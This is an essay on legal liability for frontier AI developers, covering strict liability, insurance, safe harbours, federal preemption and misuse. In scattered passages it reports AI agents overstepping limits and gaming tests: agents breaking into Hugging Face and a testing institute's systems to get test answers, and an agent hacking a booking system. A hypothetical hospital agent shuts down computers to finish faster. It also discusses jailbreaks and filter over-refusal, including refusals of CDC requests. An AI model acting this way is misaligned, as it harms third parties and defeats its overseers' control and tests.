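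The Hugging Face break-in fits Porcaro's argument badly, though he calls it a perfect example. He says OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards, and cites a Reuters report that the company took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. This seems to resemble the case of the leaking tank car, and if OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by containing and watching its agents, a court may well decide that negligence law is enough. Another incident he mentions supports his argument better. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that specialises in testing such models, reported that one of them had tried to breach the Institute's own testing infrastructure to find the answers to an impossible task. If specialists have this trouble, reasonable care may not remove the risk.

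A bigger obstacle, which Porcaro acknowledges, is that the rule has centred on physical harm. OpenAI's agents took the answers to a test of hacking skill, but they injured nobody and broke nothing. Porcaro thinks courts could extend the rule to cover such cases, especially when an attack on computers leads to physical damage, such as the failure of a hospital's equipment. An injured patient could then claim compensation, but shops that lost a week's sales probably could not. He adds that state legislatures could act without waiting for the courts.

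Common use is also a difficulty, because so many people now use AI models that a court could hardly call using one unusual. Very few companies train frontier models, so the rule is much easier to apply to developers than to the users whom Porcaro would also hold liable.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Courts have held blasters strictly liable even though blasting is useful, but Calo is probably right about what judges will do with AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers strict liability a viable path for AI, but notes that tort law has not adopted it in most contexts. Legislation is therefore probably a better route to strict liability for AI than the courts.

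### Altman's proposal and a model bill

After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman proposed a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc's summary of Politico's reporting. This is narrower than Porcaro's idea because it covers only one kind of danger and only models with a particular ability. Someone would have to test for that ability, and if the developer did the testing, it could escape liability by not testing thoroughly.

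Much would also depend on whether the company had to pay no matter how careful it had been. A framework that made the company pay only if it had been careless would mostly repeat negligence law, although it could still help by covering financial losses.

Altman has an interest in a liability rule for cyberattacks. Kahn reports that he warned in October of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open models. OpenAI mainly sells access to models on its own servers, where it can watch what customers do, so the rule would be harder on competitors that publish their weights and cannot see how their models are used. But it would also expose OpenAI, whose agents have already attacked a real company, so the proposal is not simply a way to burden rivals.

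The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to weigh the six factors. A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage could each be totaled over twelve months to reach these thresholds.

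Because the bill includes infrastructure, a week without card payments could qualify, which removes much of the difficulty about physical harm. The bill would not help Hugging Face, whose losses were far from catastrophic. It also differs from Porcaro's proposal in who pays. Victims could claim only from the frontier developers whose work contributed to the harm, not from ordinary users or independent businesses that host or build on a model.

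### Objections to strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer that publishes a model's weights might have to pay for a crime committed by a stranger who removed the model's safeguards. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that reforms built around model safeguards would discourage open development of the most capable models. It lists California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont among the states that have tried to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification of their models.

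The problem is worst for a developer that gives its work away. Suppose an open-weight model brings the public $3 billion of benefits a year and causes $1 billion of expected harm. The public is better off with the model, but a developer that earns nothing from it and has to pay for the harm will not publish it. A company that sells its model faces a milder version of this problem, because it doesn't capture the full benefit either.

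Choi replies in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that special treatment for open models draws on charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once let charity hospitals avoid paying patients they had carelessly injured. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open and closed models to the same standards, with narrow protection for genuine non-commercial research. The Future of Life Institute proposes a compromise that would make developers strictly liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of publishing the weights.

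Choi and Atkinson make the stronger argument about equal treatment. But when charities lost their immunity, they mostly became liable for negligence, like everyone else, so that history does not show that an open-weight developer should pay for harm it took every reasonable care to avoid. If strict liability would keep a useful model off the market, a government could pay the developer for some of the public benefit, as it already pays for basic research. If a model could help strangers shut down a power grid, discouraging its publication may be the purpose of strict liability. Strict liability would do little about a foreign developer with no assets in the country, which could publish the same sort of model and ignore the judgment.

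Strict liability could also ruin small firms. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers already use contracts to push liability onto businesses that can do little to test the underlying model. Its bill exempts those businesses and covers only companies above the computing threshold in California's law. Porcaro's version has no such protection. If a dentist's AI booking agent went out of control and the company hosting it went bankrupt, the dentist could owe the whole loss.

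Kahn also suggests that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' businesses. If a developer has to pay when a hospital misuses its model, the developer may prefer to run the medical service itself, so that it can control how people use the model and keep all the profit. A contract that made the hospital pay for its own mistakes would weaken that incentive. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make such a contract unenforceable for catastrophic harm, because developers could otherwise shift the full cost onto small customers. Legislators could instead allow the contract when the customer was careless and can afford to pay.

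### What happens when the company cannot pay

This assumes that the developer could pay $1 trillion. Suppose it could pay at most $300 billion, even after selling everything it owned. The safeguard cuts the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points, so it would save the company 0.1% of $300 billion, or $300 million, in expected damages. The safeguard costs $500 million, so the company would not buy it.

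| The most the company can pay | Expected damages the safeguard saves it | Gain or loss from buying the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | Loses $400 million |
| $300 billion | $300 million | Loses $200 million |
| $500 billion | $500 million | Breaks even |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | Gains $500 million |

Damages give the company a reason to buy the safeguard only if it has at least $500 billion in assets to pay them with. Its stock market value is a poor guide to what it could pay, because its shares might be worth very little right after it caused a catastrophe, and shareholders do not have to cover the shortfall themselves. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof." Thomas expects AI developers to discount catastrophic risks because they could not pay for the damage.

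*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a small effect in the other direction, drawing on earlier economists. A company that spends money on safety has less left to compensate victims, so the victims in effect pay part of the safety bill, but only if the disaster happens. In the example, the company has a 0.1% chance of losing everything even with the safeguard, so the effect is worth 0.1% of $500 million, or $500,000, which is negligible compared with the $200 million shortfall.

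Trout also cites strong evidence from environmental law that companies behave as the theory predicts. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins linked the threat of large, long-delayed claims to a rise in the number of small companies in hazardous industries, since a small company has less to lose. An AI developer might similarly train its models through a subsidiary with few assets. The Future of Life Institute's bill addresses this by covering any company with day-to-day control over the developer's work on its models.

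Damages would not cover some harms even if the developer could pay any amount. A court can award money to the families of the dead, but it cannot compensate the dead themselves. Victims may also be unable to trace the harm to a particular company. If a terrorist used an AI model to design a pathogen and then deleted the model, investigators might never find out which one it was. If they could identify the developer in only half of such cases, its expected damages would fall by half, and it would need $1 trillion in payable assets, twice as much as before, for the safeguard to break even. A court also cannot undo the release of a pathogen, or recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them.

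### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed making developers pay for catastrophes before they happen. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Liability for AI Harms*, he is more concerned with the risk to people outside the transaction than with how developers treat their own customers. His best-known suggestion is that courts award punitive damages (damages beyond what compensates the victim) when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic.

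The extra amount a developer pays for a near miss should reflect the loss that no court could collect after a disaster. The company in the example can pay $300 billion of the $1 trillion, which leaves $700 billion. If there are about 100 near misses for every disaster, the developer should pay an extra $7 billion for each near miss.

Without the safeguard, the chance of disaster is 0.2% a year, so the company would expect a near miss every five years and punitive damages averaging $1.4 billion a year. It would also expect to pay an average of $600 million a year for actual disasters, bringing the total to $2 billion, the full expected loss to the public. If the safeguard halves both near misses and disasters, it saves the company $1 billion a year, so a company that can pay only $300 billion will now buy it.

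It is an elegant solution, but a court would have trouble carrying it out. Nobody knows whether there are 10, 100 or 10,000 near misses per disaster. Thomas objects that legislators or judges would have to define a near miss and set the damages, and would struggle to keep up with the technology. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, an award of $7 billion would be 700 times the compensation. Juries are also supposed to use punitive damages to punish bad conduct, but a careful developer may have a near miss through bad luck.

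Such large penalties would also make companies want to hide near misses. An AI company that faced a $7 billion award over a $10 million incident might disclose much less, though sometimes the victim would find out anyway, as Hugging Face did. In American aviation, by contrast, NASA has collected confidential reports of unsafe incidents since the 1970s, and pilots who report an unintentional violation usually escape a penalty. Weil's proposal would work best alongside a strict duty to disclose incidents and outside inspectors who could find any that a company concealed.

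### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes a company pay for the risk of a disaster in advance, whether or not the disaster happens. If the law required the developer to insure for the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be about $2 billion a year without the safeguard and $1 billion with it. The company would save $1 billion in premiums by spending $500 million on the safeguard, whatever its own assets were. The insurance would have to be compulsory, because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against claims it could never pay.

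But insurance also weakens a company's incentive to be careful, because the insurer will pay for an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers do enough to overcome this problem and make the public safer than if the company were uninsured. An insurer can make a company pay the first part of any claim, inspect its work, charge more for dangerous practices, refuse coverage or fund safety research.

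Trout argues that insurance can improve safety only if something already makes companies too careless, such as an inability to pay, competition, overconfident managers or the hope of a government rescue, and if the insurer is able and willing to correct it. For ordinary accidents to customers there may be little to correct, because customers will pay less for a product they think is dangerous, although this works badly when they cannot judge its safety. Trout sees the most potential for insurance in catastrophes that harm outsiders, because outsiders have no such influence over the company and managers easily neglect rare disasters. One of Trout's examples, written the year before the Hugging Face break-in, is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes.

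The evidence that insurers realise this potential is mixed. Car insurers jointly fund a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Trout also cites Judson Boomhower's study of Texas oil and gas producers, who had to start posting bonds to cover the cost of any mess they left behind. Some of the smallest producers left the business, and the industry's environmental record improved.

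Cyber insurance is a closer precedent for AI, but a less encouraging one. Thomas reports that it reduced risk only after decades of failure, and then mainly by getting companies to adopt familiar practices, such as installing updates on time. Insurers in various industries have also charged too little to win business, or helped customers hide information from the people suing them.

Trout concludes that a broad requirement to buy insurance would be a mistake for AI, and prefers one that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a jointly owned mutual of the kind Dattani proposes. A sole insurer would have no competitor to undercut it. The law would also forbid a developer from using an insurer it wholly owns, because this would only move money around inside the company. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so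 has an interest in the subject. Trout acknowledges that the article relies mainly on economic theory and does not estimate how much insurance would improve safety.

A mutual insurer for a handful of developers could inspect them closely, but it would struggle to provide enough cover. The company that can pay $300 billion needs another $200 billion of cover before the safeguard breaks even. According to Thomas, the whole private pool of American nuclear insurers offers policies of $500 million, about one four-hundredth of that additional cover, while a single commercial aircraft may be insured for $750 million to $2 billion.

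### The nuclear model

Congress addressed this problem for nuclear power in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Operators of large reactors must buy as much private insurance as is available. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator must contribute, up to a limit for each reactor. Operators now fund this second layer themselves, although Thomas describes it as the government's. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. The Act caps liability at that total, and Congress has promised to consider what to do about any further losses. In a serious accident, operators also give up most defences based on fault.

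Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for the most serious AI accidents. Developers would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be exclusive, so only the developer would pay, even if suppliers or customers had contributed to the accident. This would reduce litigation and save insurers from covering several companies for the same loss. Finally, liability would have a cap, because insurers are reluctant to cover an unlimited loss. Trout also thinks AI's benefits to the public justify keeping premiums affordable.

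Trout answers the objection that a cap favors developers by arguing that a company's liability is already limited in practice to the amount it can pay. That is a good answer if the legislature sets the cap near that amount, but a cap of $16 billion would be far below it. The safeguard would then save the company only $16 million in expected damages, compared with $300 million under uncapped strict liability. Victims might be paid more quickly and reliably, but the company would have even less financial reason to prevent the accident.

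Nuclear safety depends on direct regulation as well as liability for damages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a reactor may operate, sets safety requirements and inspects the plants. Thomas points out that regulation and insurance together did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, after which the operators set up their own inspection body. An AI liability regime based on the nuclear model should therefore include inspections as well as a cap on liability.

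### When damages need help from rules

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out when a society should rely on damages after an accident and when it should impose rules beforehand. Damages suit cases where companies know more than regulators about their risks and how to reduce them, while rules suit cases where companies could not pay for the harm or might never be successfully sued. Frontier AI developers know their models best but could not pay for the worst disasters, so both arguments apply to them.

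Damages may be enough for small, traceable harms. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. The victim can identify what happened, and either the user or the developer can easily afford to compensate her, so requiring a government licence for booking fitness classes would be unnecessary.

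Rules for a model that could help start an epidemic need to be in place beforehand, because a court could not undo the harm and many victims would not live to sue. Thomas argues for testing such models before release and for having ways to stop them in an emergency. Officials could require these precautions without estimating the exact chance of an epidemic, but they would need enough expertise to tell a serious test from a token one.

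Some rules would only need to add the incentive that damages fail to provide. The developer that can pay $300 billion loses $200 million by buying the safeguard. If a regulator inspected it every year and reliably fined it more than $200 million for lacking the safeguard, the company would do better to buy it. The regulator could also collect the fine, because the company would still have its money before a disaster. California's penalties are much too low for this, but the largest European fines would exceed $200 million for any company with a turnover above about $7 billion.

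## Whether following the rules should protect a developer from lawsuits

A developer may obey every safety rule and still release a model that hurts people. American courts usually let the victims sue. Some legislators and companies want to change this for AI, either with a safe harbour, which protects a company that meets stated requirements, or with a federal law that displaces state claims.

### Breaking a safety law and obeying one

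Suppose the town has passed its by-law requiring large dogs to wear muzzles in the park, and an unmuzzled dog bites a child. In most American states the parents do not have to argue about what a careful owner would have done. The council has already decided that, so breaking the by-law is enough to establish carelessness unless the owner has a good excuse. Lawyers call this negligence per se. (In California, it creates a presumption of negligence that the owner can try to rebut.)

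To rely on a broken law in a lawsuit, the person suing must show that the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm and that breaking it caused the harm. In an English case of 1874, a shipowner broke a law against animal disease by carrying sheep without pens, and the sea washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the sheep's owner could not rely on the law because its purpose was to stop disease. Someone harmed by an AI system could face similar trouble with SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks. A developer that publishes its framework two months late has broken the law, but the delay probably did not injure anyone.

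Now suppose the dog is wearing its muzzle, but the owner lets go of the lead beside a playground and the dog knocks a child over. The owner has obeyed the by-law but may still have been careless. Safety laws usually set a minimum, and legislators write them in advance for everyone. He may also know something the council did not, such as that his dog chases scooters. Courts therefore treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but seldom as a complete defence. This approach makes particular sense for AI developers, who know their own models much better than legislators do.

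Suppose a developer's model has passed every test required by law and by the company's own framework, and an outside auditor has confirmed this. A week before release, an engineer finds that the model, working as an agent in a hospital, sometimes shuts down other computers to finish its task faster. None of the required tests covers this behavior. Fixing the problem would cost $20 million. The executives read her memo and release the model on schedule. Three months later, agents disable equipment in several hospitals and 120 patients die.

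Under the ordinary rule, the families have a strong negligence claim. The audit is some evidence that the company was careful, but the executives knew about this danger and the auditor never looked for it. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the fix was worth buying even if the chance of this disaster was only 2%.

### California's retreat from a safe harbour

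California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have protected developers in cases like this. Private bodies licensed by the Attorney General would have certified AI models. If a model was certified when it caused harm, its developer would have had a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The bill would also have protected businesses that used the model, so the families could not have sued the hospitals either.

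The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected with an example about driverless cars. Under the bill, a company could notice serious faults in a certified system, keep its cars on the road, kill a pedestrian and owe the family nothing. The committee also noted that the bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Legislators then removed most of the protection.

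| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit | Could the families win? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | No |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care | Yes, using the memo |
| Signed September 2026 | An audit is relevant evidence | Yes, as under the ordinary rule |

The first version would have protected the executives in the example, because they did not intend to kill anyone. The second version, described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have given developers very little extra protection, although it looks like a compromise. Under the wording the Judiciary Committee printed, a claimant could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, and a claimant in a negligence case already has to produce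 evidence of carelessness.

By June 2026 the bill no longer included the liability benefit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September does not let verifiers grant liability benefits, although Thomas had described them in April as able to do so.

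Developers do not have to hire a verifier. A state agency has until the start of 2028 to decide how verifiers can qualify. A developer may pay its verifier a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. BSA, a software industry group, opposed the bill partly because it thought the safeguards on verifiers' competence were inadequate. A court can take account of that weakness by giving a poor audit very little weight, which it could not have done under the original bill.

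### The Illinois bill

Illinois considered a much stronger liability shield in SB 3444. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 4 February 2026, OpenAI supported it, and critics considered it unusually permissive.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would shield a developer from liability for a "critical harm" if the developer published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on the model at release. The developer would lose this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To count as critical, a harm would have to include at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. It would also have to involve either a chemical, biological,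 radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

The protocol could be quite undemanding. It had to summarize the company's tests and danger thresholds and include an "illustrative summary" of what the company might do if a model crossed a threshold. The bill didn't assign anyone to check the protocol, so a court would probably have been the first to examine it, after a disaster. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's code of practice, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, even if the agency was not satisfied with what it found.

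In the hospital example, the families would have to prove recklessness, and the memo might be enough to prove it, because the executives knew of the danger and ignored it. The families could also argue that the company skipped its own procedure for deciding when a new risk needs further assessment. The protocol had to describe that procedure, so a company that skipped it might lose the shield.

But suppose the memo had sat unread in a manager's inbox. That looks more like carelessness than recklessness, and the families would probably get nothing. If the same mistake had killed 80 people and seriously injured nobody else, their families could have sued for ordinary negligence, because the shield would apply only to larger disasters. A legislature might want to limit claims that could bankrupt a useful company, but this bill did not cap damages or provide another source of compensation.

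The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The state instead enacted SB 315 (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). That law will require large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028 (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). It gives victims no right to sue for a breach of the law itself, but they should still be able to bring ordinary negligence claims.

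### When federal law displaces state claims

Negligence and product liability in the United States are mostly matters of state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also say expressly which state laws it overrides. This is called preemption, and it can protect a company from lawsuits even if Congress never mentions a safe harbour.

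For medical products, whether federal approval blocks a lawsuit depends heavily on the wording of the statute. In 2008 the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter, and the federal statute on medical devices barred states from adding different safety requirements. The Court treated an award of damages as one of those requirements. A year later, it upheld an award of more than $6 million to a musician who lost an arm because of an injected drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the statute on drugs had no similar clause, and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the agency's permission.

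A federal AI law modelled on the device statute could defeat the hospital families' claim if an agency had approved the model. But the families would have a good argument under the reasoning in the drug case, because the developer was free to fix the fault itself.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", as reported in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have displaced state laws on frontier developers but not laws of general applicability, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the draft should not pass as written but a version with narrower preemption and stronger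 federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It went to House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and has not become law. The bill, published in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Large developers would have similar federal duties instead. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier with continuous access to their records.

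The bill leaves states free to enforce "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers. Negligence law seems to fit that description, so the families could probably still sue, although the bill does not mention negligence. The company's lawyers might cite a 2000 Supreme Court decision about a car without an airbag. The federal car-safety statute said that meeting its standards did not exempt anyone from ordinary liability, but the Court still blocked the claim because regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety equipment. A developer could similarly argue that Congress had let it choose its own safeguards.

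The FRONTIER Act might also prevent the deaths. If the verifier saw the memo and concluded that its earlier approval no longer held, it would have seven days to report this to the government. If it judged a catastrophe imminent, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of $10 million a day. But the verifier would have to find out about the memo first. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, and the engineer in the example might need one.

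The FRONTIER Act gives immunity to the verifier, not the developer. A victim could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need unusually strong evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept a job in which one mistake could cost billions. But a verifier that carelessly missed the memo would owe the families nothing, which makes their claim against the developer more important.

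The verifier would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, that test would let a sufficiently useful model pass without a $500 million safeguard, even when the safeguard is worth its cost. Courts applying negligence law would consider whether the developer should have taken the missing precaution, which is a better test.

Senators have been negotiating a separate bill, whose reported terms Stan (2026) summarised in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under those terms, developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, the government could block unsafe models, and the bill would override state AI laws. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. No text had been published, so it was unclear whether the hospital families could sue for a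 breach of the federal duty or would lose their state claims.

### Whether protection is worth its price

The best argument for protection is that a developer cannot know in advance whether a jury will consider its precautions adequate. Jurors hear the case after the disaster, when the missing precaution looks obvious. Different juries may also disagree. A jury in Texas might blame a company for publishing test results that helped an attacker, while one in Oregon blames another company for keeping similar results secret. Under a clear national standard, both companies would know what to publish.

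A safe harbour also gives companies a reason to accept outside checks that no law requires. The final version of California's SB 813 offers little such incentive, and some developers may decide against the checks. Thomas describes a stronger design in which companies that join a certified private body get a liability shield. If one member's lapse causes the government to decertify the body, every member loses its shield, so each has a reason to watch the others. Thomas points out that this pressure would be weak in a body with few members, and frontier AI has few companies.

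Certainty also depends on clear requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the original SB 813, even though the bill included a shield, partly because it found the terms "heightened care" and "significant harm" unclear. More precise requirements would help companies but would go out of date sooner. A shield based on the 2023 commitments might have protected a company that ran a careless internal test in 2026.

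If meeting a standard fully protects a company from lawsuits, the company also gains nothing in court by doing more than the standard requires. The developer that can pay at most $300 billion in damages already loses $200 million by buying the $500 million safeguard. If the standard omits that safeguard, buying it no longer reduces the developer's damages, so the developer loses the full $500 million. A regulator would then have to threaten a fine of more than $500 million, instead of $200 million, to persuade the developer to buy it.

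The California Senate Judiciary Committee also worried that certifiers competing for customers may lower their standards. Its other concern was that if only intentional misconduct removes the shield, a company has a reason not to look for new dangers, because what it finds could be used to show intent. In the hospital example, the company might discourage the engineer from writing the memo.

Victims can lose a great deal when the law shields companies from lawsuits. Michigan passed a law in 1995 that protected drug companies from most product liability suits if the FDA had approved the drug. In 2011 a court held that the law prevented even the state from recovering money it had spent on Vioxx, a painkiller that its manufacturer had withdrawn because of heart risks. Michigan repealed the shield in 2023. Congress did better by victims in 1986, when it protected makers of childhood vaccines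 from many lawsuits but set up a compensation fund, now paid for by a small tax on each dose. The Illinois bill had no such fund, and it would be hard to raise enough through a tax to cover a $1 trillion disaster.

The case for a shield is strongest when a competent agency has examined the particular danger and can change its requirements as it learns more. At the time of the catheter case, the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on average reviewing each application for a device in the highest-risk class. SB 3444 would have given AI developers broad protection without requiring anyone to review their protocols.

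Legislators who want to encourage audits could offer a smaller reward by protecting audited developers from punitive damages, but not from paying compensation. Several states do this for makers of FDA-approved drugs, and some withdraw the protection if the company kept important information from the agency. Under such a rule, the hospital families could still recover their losses, and a developer that had hidden the memo from its auditor could also owe punitive damages.

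## Where the responsibility ends and what government may not demand

In the hospital example, the executives knew about the fault and could have fixed it for $20 million, so their responsibility was clear. Many harms also depend on a choice by someone outside the company. In those cases, the developer's share of the responsibility depends on whether it could have foreseen the harm, how much control it had, what prevention would have cost, and how much prevention would have hindered people who use the model for good purposes.

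### Misuse, faulty products and altered models

If a thief breaks into a locked kennel and sets the large dog on an enemy, the thief is to blame. If the owner knew thieves were active in his street and left the kennel open, he is partly to blame too.

Developers know that some customers will try to misuse their models, for example to break into computers. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can limit this by blocking dangerous requests, looking for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. But people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which work only in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5, a model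 released in June 2026, without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still thought it likely that somebody would eventually find one, so it tried to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate any that appeared.

A stricter filter would stop more criminals, but also more honest customers. Suppose a developer receives 100 million requests about computer security each month, 10,000 of them from criminals. Its filter stops 95% of the criminal requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the others, or about a million. A stricter filter would stop 99% of the criminal requests but wrongly refuse 10% of the others. It would block 400 more criminal requests and about 9 million more honest ones, or about 22,500 honest requests for each criminal one. The stricter filter is probably a mistake if the 400 requests would have led to petty fraud, but it may be worth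 having if one of them could have shut down a country's hospitals.

The honest customers can include people who protect the public. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's main model, refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

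In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) argues that a rule requiring perfect control might rule out useful frontier models, and that the aim should be to make misuse harder. That seems right. A developer owes the public reasonable obstacles to misuse and a quick response when they fail, but it cannot guarantee that nobody will commit a crime with its model. Developers sometimes add that criminals could get the same help from a rival's model. This may be true, but if every developer relied on that argument, none would block anything.

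Suppose a software company uses a frontier model to build a tool for pharmacists, and the model occasionally misplaces the decimal point in a dose. The software company could spend $50,000 on a check that rejects any dose above the safe maximum. The model's developer might spend $30 million retraining the model and still not remove every error, and it may not know that the tool exists. Most of the responsibility therefore lies with the software company. But the developer must be honest about what its model cannot do reliably, because its customers would otherwise have to discover each weakness themselves. If it knew about the decimal errors and kept quiet, or advertised the model as safe for prescriptions, it shares responsibility if a patient dies.

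Sometimes the customer has nearly all the control. When Anthropic supplies Claude for American defence systems, it hands over a finished model and cannot see what users ask. The defence department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Anthropic can still warn the department about the model's weaknesses but cannot supervise how soldiers use it.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* notes that nobody can withdraw a model's weights once a developer has published them, so the developer's responsibility depends mainly on its decision to publish. The developer can easily foresee that strangers will remove the safeguards, so before release it should test what the model can do without them. If the altered model offers criminals little that they cannot already get for free, publishing the weights may be reasonable. If it could guide an amateur through making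 a pathogen, the developer should keep the weights private, even though researchers and small companies would lose a model they could run and study themselves.

A developer's responsibility is smaller when someone else adds most of the danger. For example, a stranger might spend $50 million training the developer's published model on stolen military data and give it an ability that no reasonable test would have predicted. The developer made this possible, but so did the companies that supplied the chips and electricity.

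### Who decides how much risk to accept

Some risk, called residual risk, remains even after a developer takes every reasonable precaution. In October 2026, Sam Altman said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world must accept AI's 'bad things'*). He would not severely restrict access to prevent every hack and scam, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI. He would accept "bounded risks" that people understand, but not catastrophic ones.

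The first half of this is hard to dispute, since societies accept some deaths in return for cars and medicines. The second half is stricter than it sounds. In September, Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1% (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). A developer that has bought the $500 million safeguard still has a 0.1% chance of disaster each year, so by Altman's standard it should stop. No frontier developer can show that its risk is zero, so the standard, taken literally, forbids the work. If it is not taken literally, somebody has to decide which small risks to ignore, and in the United States that decision falls mostly to the company.

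Altman himself told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Just Security makes a similar argument about Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave it to a few providers of critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems. No American regulator could have stopped the company from releasing the model widely. Just Security considers Anthropic's choice reasonable but objects that the public had to rely on the company's goodwill.

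A developer's expertise helps it estimate a risk, but does not entitle it to decide that other people should bear it. An engineer may know that a dam has a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, but the people who live below it should have a say in whether anyone builds it. The residents cannot each have a veto, because then a single objection could stop any project. Legislatures and public agencies are a better way to decide, because they can hear from both the engineer and the residents, and voters can replace legislators who choose badly.

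Public institutions may still set the level too high or too low. They also leave out some of the people at risk, since the retired teacher in Leeds cannot vote in California or for the US Congress. Her exclusion is a good argument for international standards, which Altman also wants, but a poor one for leaving the decision to the company, where she has no vote either.

Just Security would let regulators test models and pause a release when a model crosses a threshold set in advance. To protect innovation, it would not let them interfere with companies' own training or testing. Such a rule would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, so the power to decide how much risk is acceptable must also cover work inside the company.

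Some tasks belong to the state however responsible the developers are, much as the United Nations' principles on business leave the duty to protect people with governments:

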